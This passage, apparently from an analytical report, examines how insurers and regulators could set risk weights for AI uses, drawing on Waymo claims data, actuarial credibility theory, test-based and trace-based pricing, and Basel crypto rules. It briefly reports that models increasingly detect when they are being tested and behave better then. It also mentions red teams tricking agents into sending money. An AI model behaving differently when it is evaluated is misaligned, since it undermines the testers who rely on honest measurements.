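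Other biases run the opposite way. OpenAI and Anthropic report more violations as they get better at finding them, which inflates the incident index. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement than the combined indices, which fell by an average of 56% a year. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. Failures per unit of usage probably did fall, but the 80% figure is too uncertain to use in setting prices.

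Even a real 80% fall in frequency wouldn't lower the expected loss if the average loss grew fivefold. Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are growing. They contrast the Air Canada refund with a 2025 lawsuit alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They also expect that some current wrongful-death suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions. But these are the most extreme cases, and nobody knows how the average loss has changed.

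The ratio's main limitation for setting weights is that it pools every use. It might help an insurer decide whether to raise or lower all its AI premiums together, but it can't show whether loan screening is riskier than answering customer queries.

Splitting the ratio by use would make the numbers smaller, and they would go out of date just as quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, the oldest claims in an insurer's three-year record would come from agents whose longest tasks were about 1/500 as long as today's.

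### Autonomous driving

Losses from driverless taxis are much better documented, because their operators count the miles and other people's insurers learn of the crashes. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) compares liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, with claims against human drivers in the same areas. The human figures come from the reinsurer Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. At the human rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims. Waymo had nine and two, reductions of 88% and 92%. Compared only with recent human-driven models, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

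This gives a real risk weight of about 0.08 for injury claims per mile driven by Waymo, relative to a human driver. But the figure rests on only two claims, and luck could easily have raised or lowered that number. A 95% interval for the long-run average over that distance is about 0.24 to 7.2 claims, so the weight could be from 0.01 to 0.28. Even at 0.28, Waymo would have far fewer injury claims per mile than human drivers.

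Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) looked at crashes instead of claims, across 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than their benchmark for human drivers. Waymo employees wrote much of both studies, which is a reason for some caution, but US regulators require Waymo to report its crashes, so outsiders can check many of the figures. The results apply only to Waymo's cars on the roads where they drove, and another company's robotaxis would need their own record.

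Neither study covers enough miles to support strong conclusions about deaths. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, used a US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 0.6 deaths would be expected in 56.7 million miles, so even a record with no deaths wouldn't show that a car was safer than average.

A simple rule shows how long a clean record has to be. Suppose each of n independent trials has a probability p of failure. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

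(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. If an AI system pays 1,000 invoices without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars. Showing with 95% confidence that a car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes 3 ÷ (1.09/100 million), or about 275 million, miles of driving without a death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

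Large fleets can cover such distances much faster. Waymo's published total reached 127 million driverless miles by September 2025. But the company kept changing its software during those miles, so adding them together assumes that the newer versions are at least as safe as the older ones. Without that assumption, the count would have to restart after every major update.

The rule also understates the risk from AI systems that can all fail together, because it treats trials as independent. If an invoice agent has a hidden flaw that no fraudster has found yet, a million correct payments are very weak evidence about what will happen once one finds it. For this kind of failure, the relevant number of trials is closer to the number of serious attempts to attack the agent than to the number of invoices.

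### Which weights the record can support

Suppose an insurer knew how many loan screenings and how many customer queries AI had handled, and had recorded ten losses from each use. If the observed loss rate for one use were ten times the other, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from about 4 to 24. With 100 losses from each use, it would narrow to about 8 to 13. Outside driving, there seems to be no public record that has even ten losses for a single use and a matching count of tasks.

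The loss record supports a numerical weight on ordinary liability claims per mile for Waymo's driverless taxis relative to human drivers, but it doesn't support numerical frequencies for loan screening, medical advice or coding relative to one another. Incident counts can't replace loss data, because a popular, closely watched use can easily have more incidents than a dangerous one.

Severity looks easier to estimate than frequency, because evidence from outside AI can help. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses records such as cyber insurance claims to check how large a loss from an AI agent might be, but does not use them to estimate how often losses occur. This seems right, because a mistaken payment of €50,000 costs about the same whether a clerk or an agent makes it, but clerks and agents may make such mistakes at very different rates.

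With this kind of evidence, a regulator or insurer could sort AI uses into a few wide bands by how much one failure can cost, perhaps with a factor of ten between bands. A chatbot that can promise only small refunds belongs well below an agent that can move a company's money. The record can't justify a weight of 10 over a weight of 5, so an insurer that needs such precision will have to combine its limited loss data with other information. The record is even less useful for estimating a one-in-a-thousand-year loss, because businesses have used generative AI on a large scale for only about four years.

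## Credibility theory: how much to trust a use's own losses

Actuaries have been combining thin loss data with other information for more than a century. Their method, called credibility theory, takes a weighted average:

estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × starting weight

Own experience is the loss rate in a group's own record. The starting weight is the estimate one would use if the group had no record. The credibility factor, Z, runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the estimate that comes from the group's own losses. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, give the example of a driver who had three accidents in five years, or 0.6 a year, in a population that averages 0.2. The driver may be careless or may have been unlucky, so the best estimate is probably between the two rates. With a Z of 0.25, the estimate would be 0.3 accidents a year.

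An AI use with accurate records can still have a low Z, such as 0.2, if those records are too short. Atkinson (2019), in *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*, quotes a warning from the actuary Don Behan that people outside the profession may misread a low Z as doubt about the records themselves.

Bank regulators use a multiplier similar to Z to tie a bank's capital for operational losses to its own loss history. But credibility theory comes from insurance, where it has two competing versions.

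### The 1,082-claim standard

The older version is limited-fluctuation credibility. *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, a textbook chapter, traces it to a 1914 paper in which Albert Mowbray asked how much payroll an insurer had to cover before its own figures were dependable. The actuary chooses a tolerance and a probability, most often 5% and 90%. With those values, a group's record can be used on its own if its number of claims has a 90% chance of falling within 5% of the true average.

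Suppose a group has n claims in an average year, and that they occur independently and at a steady rate. The number of claims then follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so its standard deviation is √n. For large n the distribution is close to normal, and 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The standard is the n at which 1.645 standard deviations equal 5% of n:

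1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n

n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

A group with at least 1,082 claims gets a Z of 1. That threshold depends entirely on the chosen tolerance and probability. In Mahler and Dean's table, a tolerance of 30% and a probability of 80% require only 18 claims, while 1% and 99% require 66,349.

The 1,082 claims are also enough only for estimating frequency. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, shows that estimating total losses requires multiplying the standard by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the loss sizes divided by their mean. If the standard deviation is three times the mean, the standard rises to about 10,800 claims.

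Groups with fewer claims get partial credibility from the square-root rule:

Z = √(n / 1,082)

Random error, as a share of the group's loss rate, shrinks with the square root of the number of claims. A group with about 270 claims, a quarter of the standard, therefore has twice the error the standard allows. A Z of 0.5 halves the effect of that error on the estimate, bringing it back to the allowed level.

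US tax rules for pension plans use this method, as Atkinson describes. A plan with 100 to 1,081 deaths on record uses the square-root rule to blend its own mortality rate with the official table, while a plan with fewer than 100 must use the official table unchanged. Z therefore jumps from 0 to 0.30 at the hundredth death.

No use of AI outside driving seems to have even ten losses on public record with a matching count of tasks. Ten such losses would give a Z of only about 0.10, so an insurer that followed the rule would leave almost every use of AI at its starting weight.

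### Bühlmann's method

The square-root rule takes no account of how good the starting weight is. In 1918 Albert Whitney proposed a different formula, Z = n/(n + K), in which the actuary could choose the constant K by judgement. In 1967 the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann worked out what the constant must be to make the expected squared error of the estimate as small as possible. He and Straub extended the result in 1970 to groups whose exposure changes from year to year. Their formula is:

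Z = w / (w + k)

k = within-group variance / between-group variance

- w is the group's exposure, such as the number of tasks.
- The within-group variance measures how much the loss rate on one unit of exposure varies by chance around the group's true rate.
- The between-group variance measures how much the true rates differ from one group to another.

*Topics in Credibility Theory* (Dean, 2005) gives an intuitive derivation that starts with two estimates of a group's true rate. The first is the group's own average. The variance of its error is the within-group variance divided by the exposure w, because luck evens out as exposure grows. The second is the mean of all groups. The variance of its error is the between-group variance, which measures how widely the true rates are scattered around that mean. A good way to combine the two estimates is to weight each by the reciprocal of its variance.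 Rescaling those weights to sum to one gives w/(w + k) for the group's own average and k/(w + k) for the mean of all groups.

If all groups had the same true rate, the between-group variance would be zero, k would be infinite and Z would be zero, because any difference in a group's record would be due to luck. If the true rates differ greatly, k is small, and even a short record gets a lot of weight. Z reaches one half when a group's exposure equals k.

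### Three uses of AI

In this example, which uses invented figures, an insurer covers three uses of AI: customer service, loan screening and clinical triage (sorting patients by urgency). Across the wider population of uses the insurer knows about, the mean is 0.20 claims per million tasks, and k is 20 million tasks.

| | Customer service | Loan screening | Clinical triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (millions) | 400 | 50 | 5 |
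| Claims | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| Own rate (claims per million tasks) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Z, Bühlmann–Straub | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Estimated rate, Bühlmann–Straub | 0.105 | 0.271 | 0.160 |
| Z, square-root rule | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Estimated rate, square-root rule | 0.181 | 0.212 | 0.200 |

The insurer would get the Bühlmann–Straub estimates by adding 20 million imaginary tasks to each use's record, with four claims among them to match the average rate. With these added, loan screening has 19 claims in 70 million tasks, or 0.271 per million. Mahler and Dean show that Bayes' theorem gives exactly the same estimates if claims follow a Poisson distribution and the true rates follow a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that allows only positive values.

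Loan screening produces 2.6 times as many claims per task as customer service under Bühlmann–Straub, but only 1.2 times as many under the square-root rule. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* points to the reason for the gap, which is that the derivation of the square-root rule assumes the starting weight has almost no variance. The rule limits how far luck can move the estimate, but it does not allow for the starting weight being badly wrong.

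In this example, that possibility matters more than luck. If claims are Poisson, the within-group variance is 0.20 per million tasks, so a k of 20 implies a between-group variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The overall mean is therefore typically off by about 0.1 for any one use, while customer service's own rate, based on 40 claims, is typically off by only about 0.016. A Z of 0.19 would be right for customer service only if true rates varied by about 5% between uses.

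Waymo had two injury claims, against 26 expected from human drivers, and this record can be used to compare the two methods. The starting weight is the human rate, set to 1. With two claims, the square-root rule gives a Z of 0.04 and an estimate of 0.96, almost the same as the starting weight. For Bühlmann–Straub, we assume that the true rates of different driving systems have a standard deviation of 0.5 around the human rate, and we measure exposure in claims expected at the human rate. Then w is 26 and k is 4, so Z is 0.87 and the estimate is 0.20. That is inside the range of 0.01 to 0.28 that the claims alone support, while 0.96 is far outside it. The square-root rule bases Z on the number of claims, so it gives little weight to a record with few claims even when many were expected.

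The square-root rule makes more sense for an insurer that is renewing an established price and wants to avoid large changes for its customers. Most AI uses have no established price. Atkinson lists new types of coverage among the cases where limited-fluctuation results may be distorted, because there may be no suitable earlier rate to fall back on. Bühlmann–Straub therefore looks like the better method for AI risk weights, although it also has a serious problem.

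### Why triage comes out too safe

Bühlmann–Straub gives clinical triage an estimated rate of 0.160, which would make it safer than the average use. This estimate assumes that triage is a random draw from the same population as the other uses. That assumption is implausible because deciding which patients can wait is more dangerous than most things AI systems do, and five million tasks without a claim are not enough to show otherwise.

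The insurer can fix this by choosing a starting weight that suits the use. If it replaces the overall mean with 1.0 claim per million tasks, perhaps taken from the record of nurses doing the same work, and keeps k at 20, the estimate becomes 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.80, which is five times the earlier figure even though the use's own record hasn't changed.

The new estimate may be too high. If the true rate were 1.0, the chance of seeing no claims in five million tasks would be less than 1%. Keeping k at 20 gives the borrowed starting weight as much influence as 20 million tasks of evidence, which is a lot. An insurer that thought the rates of similar uses had a standard deviation of 0.5 around 1.0 would set k at 4 and get an estimate of 0.44. But patients can take years to discover an injury and sue, so the lack of claims may only mean that they haven't arrived yet. With so short a record,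 the estimate depends mostly on the insurer's judgement about the starting weight and k.

Multiplying these rates by assumed claim sizes gives the risk weights:

| | Customer service | Loan screening | Clinical triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated claims per million tasks | 0.105 | 0.271 | 0.80 |
| Average claim | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss per million tasks | $524 | $13,571 | $400,000 |
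| Risk weight | 1 | 26 | 764 |

Severity accounts for most of the differences between the weights. Average claims differ by a factor of 100 between customer service and triage, while frequencies differ by a factor of less than 8. Triage would still have a weight of 424 with the estimate of 0.44, and 153 with the implausible 0.160. The ranking of the three uses is therefore much more reliable than the weights, as long as the assumed severities are roughly right.

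### Testing the premises on AI

Triage doesn't fit the assumption that all the groups are comparable draws from one population. Actuaries handle this with hierarchical models, which sort groups into larger groups. The estimate for triage would move towards the average for health-care uses, and that average would move towards the average for all uses by an amount that depends on how much health-care data there was. *Effective Experience Rating for Large Insurance Portfolios via Surrogate Modeling* (Calcetero Vanegas, Badescu and Lin, 2024) describes models with several such layers as common in credibility work.

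*In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (Padayachy, Richman and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to select similar policies and base its predictions partly on their claims. The model was tested on French motor insurance data and can make predictions for a car brand that was absent from its training data. A new use of AI, like a new car brand, has no history of its own. But the new brand joins a market full of insured cars with long claims records, while a new medical use of AI joins a domain where the other uses have hardly any records either.

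k is also hard to estimate because few uses are well recorded, and estimating the between-group variance requires comparing many groups. A study of workers' compensation described in *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* had seven years of data on 121 occupations. Mahler and Dean say that it is usually enough to know k within a factor of two. In the example, halving or doubling k moves the estimate for loan screening only to 0.283 or 0.256. However, nobody can yet be confident of estimating k that closely for AI.

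To estimate total losses, both theories also need loss sizes to have a finite variance. Some of the distributions that actuaries use for very large losses have an infinite variance, and then k has no usable value. The normal approximation behind the 1,082 claims also fails, because it requires a finite second moment (the average of the squared losses), as *On Approximations in Limited Fluctuation Credibility Theory* notes.

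A finite variance can be nearly as bad. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 AI claims cost $500, about as much as Air Canada's refund, and the other costs $100 million, Allianz's figure for a single very large case. Full credibility for total losses then requires about 1.07 million claims.

The usual remedy is to count each claim only up to a cap of, say, $100,000. The insurer applies credibility to the capped losses and adds a charge for the excess, estimated from broader data. In this example, the cap reduces the standard to about 31,000 claims. But the average claim is about $100,500 before the cap and only about $600 after it, so more than 99% of the expected loss is in the excess, where the use's own record is almost no help.

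Capping also doesn't help estimate the tail loss, meaning the loss in a rare bad year. As Calcetero Vanegas and colleagues point out, the Bühlmann formula estimates only the mean, not the variance or the tail loss, so it can't be used to set a capital requirement.

The method also assumes that each group's true rate stays constant over time. Dean calls this a major assumption that is "easily violated in practice", because young drivers gain experience and firms adopt safety measures. AI systems change much faster than drivers or firms do.

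Actuaries can respond by giving old data less weight. Suppose loan screening handles 50 million tasks a year, and the insurer halves the weight of its data every six months. The effective exposure will never exceed about 36 million tasks, so with a k of 20 million, Z will never exceed 0.64. Without the discount, Z would reach 0.96 after ten years. The faster AI changes, the more the estimate depends on the starting weight, and waiting for more data won't remove that dependence.

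Another option is to estimate a trend. In the workers' compensation study, the best-fitting statistical model gave each occupation its own trend, which lowered the predicted losses for one occupation by about 10%. But seven years of AI claims would span many generations of AI models, and a trend can't predict what happens when a firm replaces one with another. In that case it may be better to treat the new version as a new member of the group and use the old version's estimate as its starting weight.

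Bühlmann–Straub also assumes that doubling the exposure halves the variance of the observed loss rate. This is reasonable if tasks fail independently, but not if a single flaw can affect all of them. The insurer can allow for this by adding a term for shared failures:

Z = B / (B + S + W/w)

B is the between-group variance, W is the within-group variance, and S is the variance from shared causes, which doesn't shrink as exposure grows. If S is 0.01 in the example, the same as B, the Z for customer service falls from 0.95 to 0.49, and no number of tasks could raise it above 0.5. S depends on rare failures, so nobody has a good estimate of it for any use of AI.

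Finally, the estimate depends on measuring exposure accurately. If loan screening had really handled 100 million tasks instead of 50 million, its own rate would be 0.15 and its estimate would be 0.158 instead of 0.271, moving it from worse than average to better than average. Revenue or the volume of text processed could replace the number of tasks when tracking one use over time, but not when comparing uses that involve very different amounts of money or text per task.

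This premise is probably the easiest to make true, because an insurer could refuse to cover any bank that doesn't report how many loan applications its system has screened.

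## Setting a starting weight without losses

A new use of AI has no loss history of its own, so Z is close to zero and the starting weight is almost the whole estimate. An insurer or regulator can take a starting weight from a similar activity, from tests, from experts, from an inspection score, or from a rule that assumes the worst until someone proves otherwise.

### Borrowing from human error and older insurance

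The most obvious substitute for loss data is the cost of the same mistakes when people make them. If a bank knows its loan officers wrongly refuse 2 applicants in 1,000, and each wrongful refusal costs it €500 on average, it can set the starting weight for an AI loan screener at €1 per application.

Trout and colleagues recommend this approach for severity. They argue that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so, and that this also holds for data breaches, bad financial advice and defamation. This is mostly right for single mistakes. But a loan officer who misreads a rule affects only the applications they handle, while a model can make the same mistake in every application until somebody notices, and the lender may then face one large lawsuit over 10,000 small errors.

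An insurer can also start from the rate for an older type of policy. Leung and colleagues list several types that may already cover AI losses without mentioning AI, including cyber, crime, employment practices, and technology errors and omissions (which covers technology firms when their products or services fail a client). The insurer could base the rate for a tool that screens job applicants on employment practices insurance, and the rate for an agent that pays invoices on crime insurance.

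The choice of policy can change the starting weight a lot. An AI coding agent, for example, could plausibly fall under either cyber insurance or technology errors and omissions insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts typical premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit (the most that the insurer will pay) for cyber, and 0.3% to 3% for technology errors and omissions. For €10 million of cover, a cyber premium would be €5,000 to €50,000, and a technology errors and omissions premium would be €30,000 to €300,000.

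Actuaries in US workers' compensation borrow more carefully. When a small class of work has hardly any claims in a small state, they use the same class's losses from other states, adjusted for differences in the general cost of injuries. Werner and Modlin describe one version, named after the actuary Frank Harwayne. Suppose roofers' injuries cost $20 per $100 of payroll in a large state. For the same mix of jobs, injuries cost an average of $2.00 per $100 of payroll in the large state and $1.50 in the small one. The starting weight for roofers in the small state is then $20 × 1.50/2.00, or $15.

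The same step could convert human loss rates into AI ones if AI were better or worse than people by a similar factor in every job. If AI systems produced half as many claims as people in the uses where both have a record, an insurer could halve the human rate for a use where AI has none. But while roofers in two states do the same work and have the same kinds of accidents, an AI system can be much better than a person at one task and much worse at the next. The only good record is Waymo's, with about 0.08 times the human rate of injury claims, and an insurer should not apply that driving ratio to nurses' error rates to price AI triage.

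Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, tries to allow for failures that the old process never had. One example is a warehouse where an AI-driven robot takes over picking. The analyst starts with the distribution already fitted to older machinery and mixes in a small chance of something much worse:

F_AI = (1 − ε) × F_old + ε × F_extreme

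Here F_old is the distribution of outcomes under the old process, F_extreme is a heavy-tailed distribution, and ε is the probability that an outcome comes from F_extreme. Experts choose ε and the shape of the tail, then revise both as data arrive.

Suppose the old process loses €1 per task and an extreme failure costs €1 million on average. If the experts set ε at 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is about €11 per task, and more than 90% of that estimate comes from ε, which nobody has measured. If they set ε at 1 in a million, the expected loss is about €2. The shape of the tail is just as important. Perrier suggests a generalised Pareto distribution. Raising its shape parameter from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the average extreme loss five times as large, and raising it to 1 makes the average infinite.

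Perrier also describes a simpler version. The analyst assumes that AI behaves exactly like the process it replaces, refits the distribution as data come in, and checks whether it still fits. This should work well for common errors, which show up quickly. But ruling out a rate of one extreme failure per 100,000 tasks takes about 300,000 tasks without one, even if the tasks are independent and the model never changes.

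### Test results as loss estimates

Tests have the advantage of measuring the AI system itself. Trout and colleagues propose two kinds. A performance evaluation runs the system on realistic work and counts its failures, which gives an estimate of frequency. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the system fail as badly as possible, which gives an idea of severity. The results enter a pricing formula:

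premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose a loan screener wrongly refuses 20 applicants in 10,000 simulated applications, or 0.2%. If one wrongful refusal in 100 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs €50,000, the expected loss is 0.002 × 0.01 × 50,000, or €1 per application. With a system factor of 0.8 for good safeguards, a sector factor of 1.5, an accumulation loading of 1.2 and a profit margin of 10%, the premium is about €1.60 per application.

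The test supplied only the 0.2%. The share of failures that turn into claims matters just as much, and testing the model cannot reveal it because it depends on whether applicants find out and whether they sue. If the €50,000 already comes from claims against lenders, raising the charge with a sector factor for lending counts the same risk twice.

Trout and colleagues point out that tests can still distinguish between two systems built on the same model, which an industry average can't do, and that they measure the current system, whereas claims come from its predecessors. Tests are also cheap to repeat, so an insurer could see how a system handles 10,000 simulated loan applications before the bank has processed a real one.

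It is harder to accept that red teaming sets an upper limit on severity, because a cleverer attacker might cause a larger loss than the red team did. If a red team tricks an agent into sending €1 million to a stranger, that shows only that the firm could lose at least that much. A firm gets a true upper limit from restrictions the model can't override, such as a bank account that refuses any payment above €50,000.

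Failure rates may also differ between tests and real work. Real customers give stranger instructions than test designers do, and criminals change their methods once a defence works. Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, as UK AISI has reported. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low, and an insurer can't tell by how much. Firms can also tune their systems to a known test.

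The best check would be to compare test failures with claims for the same systems. With enough data, an insurer could estimate how many claims to expect per thousand test failures and whether that ratio is stable across uses. But *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* notes that closed claim histories for AI agents don't exist yet.

### Pricing from an agent's log

That paper tries to get from behaviour to money without claims. Its method, trace-economic underwriting, prices one customer's task at a time from the trace, which is the log of the agent's actions. It has four steps:

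1. Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or paying.
2. Each action gets a score for irreversibility, from 0 for reading a file to 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion. The method multiplies this by a weighted sum of how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when the action came, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused any loss.
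3. The session's risk score, R, gives 60% weight to the average action and 40% to the riskiest ones. A formula turns it into a probability of failure: p = 1/(1 + e^−(6R − 3)).
4. The expected claim is this probability times the likely loss, after adjusting for the policy's terms and the strength of the evidence.

In the paper's worked example, an agent fixes a program that reads dates and then converts a customer's live database. Eight of its ten actions only read or check things and score 0. The edit scores 0.081 and the conversion 0.621, so the average across all ten is 0.070. R is 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621, or 0.290, and the probability of failure is 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is higher, at $12,324, mostly because it includes a margin for very bad outcomes.

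The 6 and the −3 in the formula are defaults that an insurer would have to recalibrate for each domain. For the same log, changing the −3 to −5 would cut the probability of failure to 3.7% and the expected loss to about $1,080. The dollar figure therefore depends heavily on a setting that an insurer can calibrate only with data from real failures.

For its simulated portfolio, the paper took failure probabilities from published benchmarks and loss sizes from scenarios, which it checked against 31 public cases. Multiplying them gives a set of starting weights:

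| | Documents | Web and support | Coding | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed probability of failure per task | 7% | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| Assumed average loss | $4,100 | $13,400 | $24,300 | $501,000 |
| Expected loss per task | $287 | $1,340 | $2,916 | $75,150 |
| Weight relative to documents | 1 | 4.7 | 10 | 262 |

No firm would use an agent that lost $75,000 on an average financial task, so these levels can't describe ordinary work. The finance figure is based partly on Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost about $460 million through faulty software in 2012. The paper presents its results as evidence about which policies work better, not as insurance rates. The order of the four domains is plausible, but the 262 comes almost entirely from the assumed loss sizes, which differ by a factor of 122, while the failure probabilities differ by a factor of two.

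In the main result, the average pricing error fell from $17,700 with one flat price to $569 with trace-based prices. A large improvement was almost guaranteed, because the simulation generated its traces from the same hidden failure probabilities that the pricing method was supposed to estimate.

On a harder test, using 5,000 real logs from coding agents, the method ranked a random failed task above a random successful one 63.7% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, a neural network scored 67.6%, and R alone scored 54.8%. The formula that turns R into a probability can't change the ranking, so the improvement from 54.8% to 63.7% must come from something else in the model. In a small trial on customer service tasks, the relationship could reverse, because some agents failed by doing too little. A score that works for coding may therefore be useless for customer service.

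In the paper, experts also reviewed 300 real traces and left 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. But they fully endorsed the reasoning about losses in only 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. The review is evidence that the rules are sensible, but it can't confirm the dollar amounts.

The method looks more useful for deciding which actions a person should check. Using it to trigger reviews on 1,000 real coding logs cut the modelled average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. It sent 18.8% of tasks for review, while a panel of AI reviewers had to send 51.3% to give the same protection. An error that doubled every assumed loss would affect this comparison much less than it would affect a premium.

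### Asking experts

Where there is no good analogy or test, someone has to guess. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke set out a way to decide whose guesses should count. Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure for each of several questions whose answers the analyst already knows. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answer falls below the low figure 5% of the time, between the low and middle figures 45%, between the middle and high figures 45%, and above the high figure 5%.

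The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would fit this pattern at least as badly by chance. Cooke multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. He can also give zero weight to experts with very poor calibration.

Suppose two experts answer ten such questions. The truth falls into Anna's four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, so her calibration score is about 0.83. Ben is overconfident. His counts are 4, 1, 1 and 4, so his score is about 0.000005. Even if Ben's narrow ranges gave him three times Anna's information score, his opinion would have almost no influence, whereas a simple average would give him half the weight.

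For AI, suitable questions are hard to find. An analyst could ask about unpublished insurance claims, or about how often a new agent will fail a given test. But someone who predicts test scores well may be no better than others at predicting how often hospitals will be sued over AI triage, and too few losses are known to ask about them directly.

Experts on AI risk also disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a median of 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap. When answers differ this much, the method of combining them can matter as much as the answers themselves. If three experts say 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 3.7%, while the geometric mean is 1%.

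Asking experts for ratios may be easier. In a 2025 study by the same institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That is a multiplier of five. A generally pessimistic expert would probably raise both figures, so some of the pessimism cancels out in the ratio.

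### Inspection scores

Property insurers charge less in communities that score better on the US Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which descends from a 1915 schedule. A community can earn up to 105.5 points: 50 for its fire department, 40 for water supply, 10 for emergency communications, and 5.5 for fire prevention work. Trout and colleagues want a similar score for AI agents, based on their safeguards, monitoring, test results and governance.

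Such a schedule is attractive because an inspector can fill it in before anything has gone wrong. But an insurer still has to work out how much money a point is worth. Fire insurers can do this by comparing communities' scores with decades of fire claims, and AI insurers can't. Trout and colleagues also cite a finding that adopting modern building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. This is good evidence for the codes, but it doesn't show how well a score predicts losses.

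Inspections also tend to change premiums only modestly. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% after engineering reports, and that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Two uses of AI can differ in risk by a factor of a hundred. A schedule is therefore better suited to adjusting a weight for one firm's safeguards than to setting the starting weight for a use.

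One could instead score each use, giving points for acting without approval, dealing with the public or handling money. Adding up the points would be a mistake, because an agent that can only read files should score close to zero even if it has all the other risk factors. The trace-based method multiplies by irreversibility for this reason.

### Assuming the worst

Bank regulators faced a similar lack of evidence with cryptoassets and chose a precautionary default. The Basel Committee (2024) requires banks to sort their cryptoassets into groups and keep checking that each one still qualifies for its group. Group 1 contains tokenised versions of ordinary assets, and stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a fixed value) that meet strict conditions. Everything else is in Group 2, where most assets get a weight of 1,250%, which means a bank must hold €100 of capital against €100 of bitcoin. Ledger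 Insights' *Basel Committee proposes hefty capital requirements for bank crypto holdings* contrasts this with the 0% weight on US Treasury bonds.

The best argument for this number is that it requires no estimates. A bank that buys €100 of a cryptoasset can't lose more than €100, so €100 of capital covers even a total loss. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the banks, which want the lower weight and know most about their own holdings. ICBA (2024), which represents US community banks, backed the Committee's decision to keep assets on permissionless blockchains, which anyone can join, out of Group 1, and agreed that some of their risks "cannot be sufficiently mitigated at present".

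An obvious objection to such a rule is that it groups very different assets together. An ordinary Treasury bond has a risk weight of 0%, but a token representing the same bond could have a weight of 1,250% if it is on a permissionless blockchain. The World Federation of Exchanges' *WFE Position on the Targeted Review of the Committee's Prudential Standard* (2026) describes tokenisation as a natural evolution of capital markets that could make them more efficient and liquid. BanklessTimes' *Lummis Leads GOP Senators in Push for Fair US Bank Crypto Capital* (2026) reported that a group of US Republican senators was pressing regulators over how they treat crypto on banks' balance sheets.

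A very high default weight can also perpetuate itself. If it stops banks from holding an asset, they never build up the record that could justify a lower weight.

The Basel Committee had agreed to implement its final revised standard by 1 January 2026. It is now reviewing parts of the standard. In February 2026 it said it had sped up the review because of recent developments in crypto markets, and in May it promised an update later in the year.

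Copying the 1,250% weight for AI wouldn't work, because the usual measures of exposure don't limit the loss from an AI system. A loan screener that earns its developer €2 per application can lead to a €50,000 claim, so even capital equal to all of the developer's revenue might not be enough. The precautionary rule needs a real cap on losses, which AI triage doesn't naturally have. For an invoice agent, the cap could be the most it can pay out from the bank account before a person steps in. A regulator could count every such agent at its cap until the firm produced evidence for a lower figure, which would also encourage firms to set low caps.

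Insurers without loss data can base a starting weight on the policy limit. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might cover leading AI developers against catastrophes for up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of about 6–10% of the limit. Ignoring expenses and profit, that premium is right if the insurer expects to pay out the full limit once every 10 to 17 years. Nobody has the data to show that catastrophes are that frequent, so much of the premium must be a charge for uncertainty about the risk.

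### Can insurers price AI this way?

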